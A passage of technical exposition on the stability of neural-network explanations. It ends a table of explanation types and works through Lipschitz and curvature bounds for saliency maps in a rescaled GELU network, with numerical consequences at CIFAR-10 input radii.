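| Gradient averaged over noise | Stable output | Yes for stability, but averaging can reduce faithfulness |
| Removal with baseline or marginal values | Stable output on altered inputs too | Yes, with the factor $2\sqrt d$ from Lin and colleagues |
| Removal with conditional values | Also a data distribution that changes gradually | No |
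| List of features sufficient for a decision | Same class when other features appear | Only if it limits the effect of revealing whole features |
| Internal features | Stable hidden layer and distance from switching points | No |
| Circuit for a task | Similar circuits from new data, and preserved behaviour | No |
| Any explanation reused after retraining | Similar explanations from retrained networks | No |

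Before accepting the claim "this GELU network is 1-Lipschitz, so its saliency maps can be trusted", a reader should check that the network is 1-Lipschitz. In a network of ten layers whose weight matrices have spectral norm 1, with nine GELU layers, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 3.0, because GELU's slope reaches 1.129. Dividing each GELU by 1.129 lowers the bound to 1. The network must also contain no standard attention, unless its inputs are separately shown to be bounded.

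According to the table, a saliency map that people use to predict nearby outputs requires low curvature. The slope of the rescaled GELU has Lipschitz constant $0.798/1.129 = 0.707$, so the layerwise formula gives a curvature bound of $9 \times 0.707 \approx 6.4$.

Within the common CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141, the gradient can therefore change by up to 0.90. Under this bound, a gradient of length 1 at the original image could turn by up to 64 degrees, and one of length 0.5 could reverse. Using the gradient to predict the score is more reliable, with an error of at most 0.063, compared with at most 0.141 when predicting no change.

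The argument supports only a narrower claim than the original, namely that this network's plain saliency map changes by less than 0.1 in length within a distance of 0.015 of any image. Someone who wants to reuse the map after retraining, or to read it as a description of the network's internal features, needs separate evidence.
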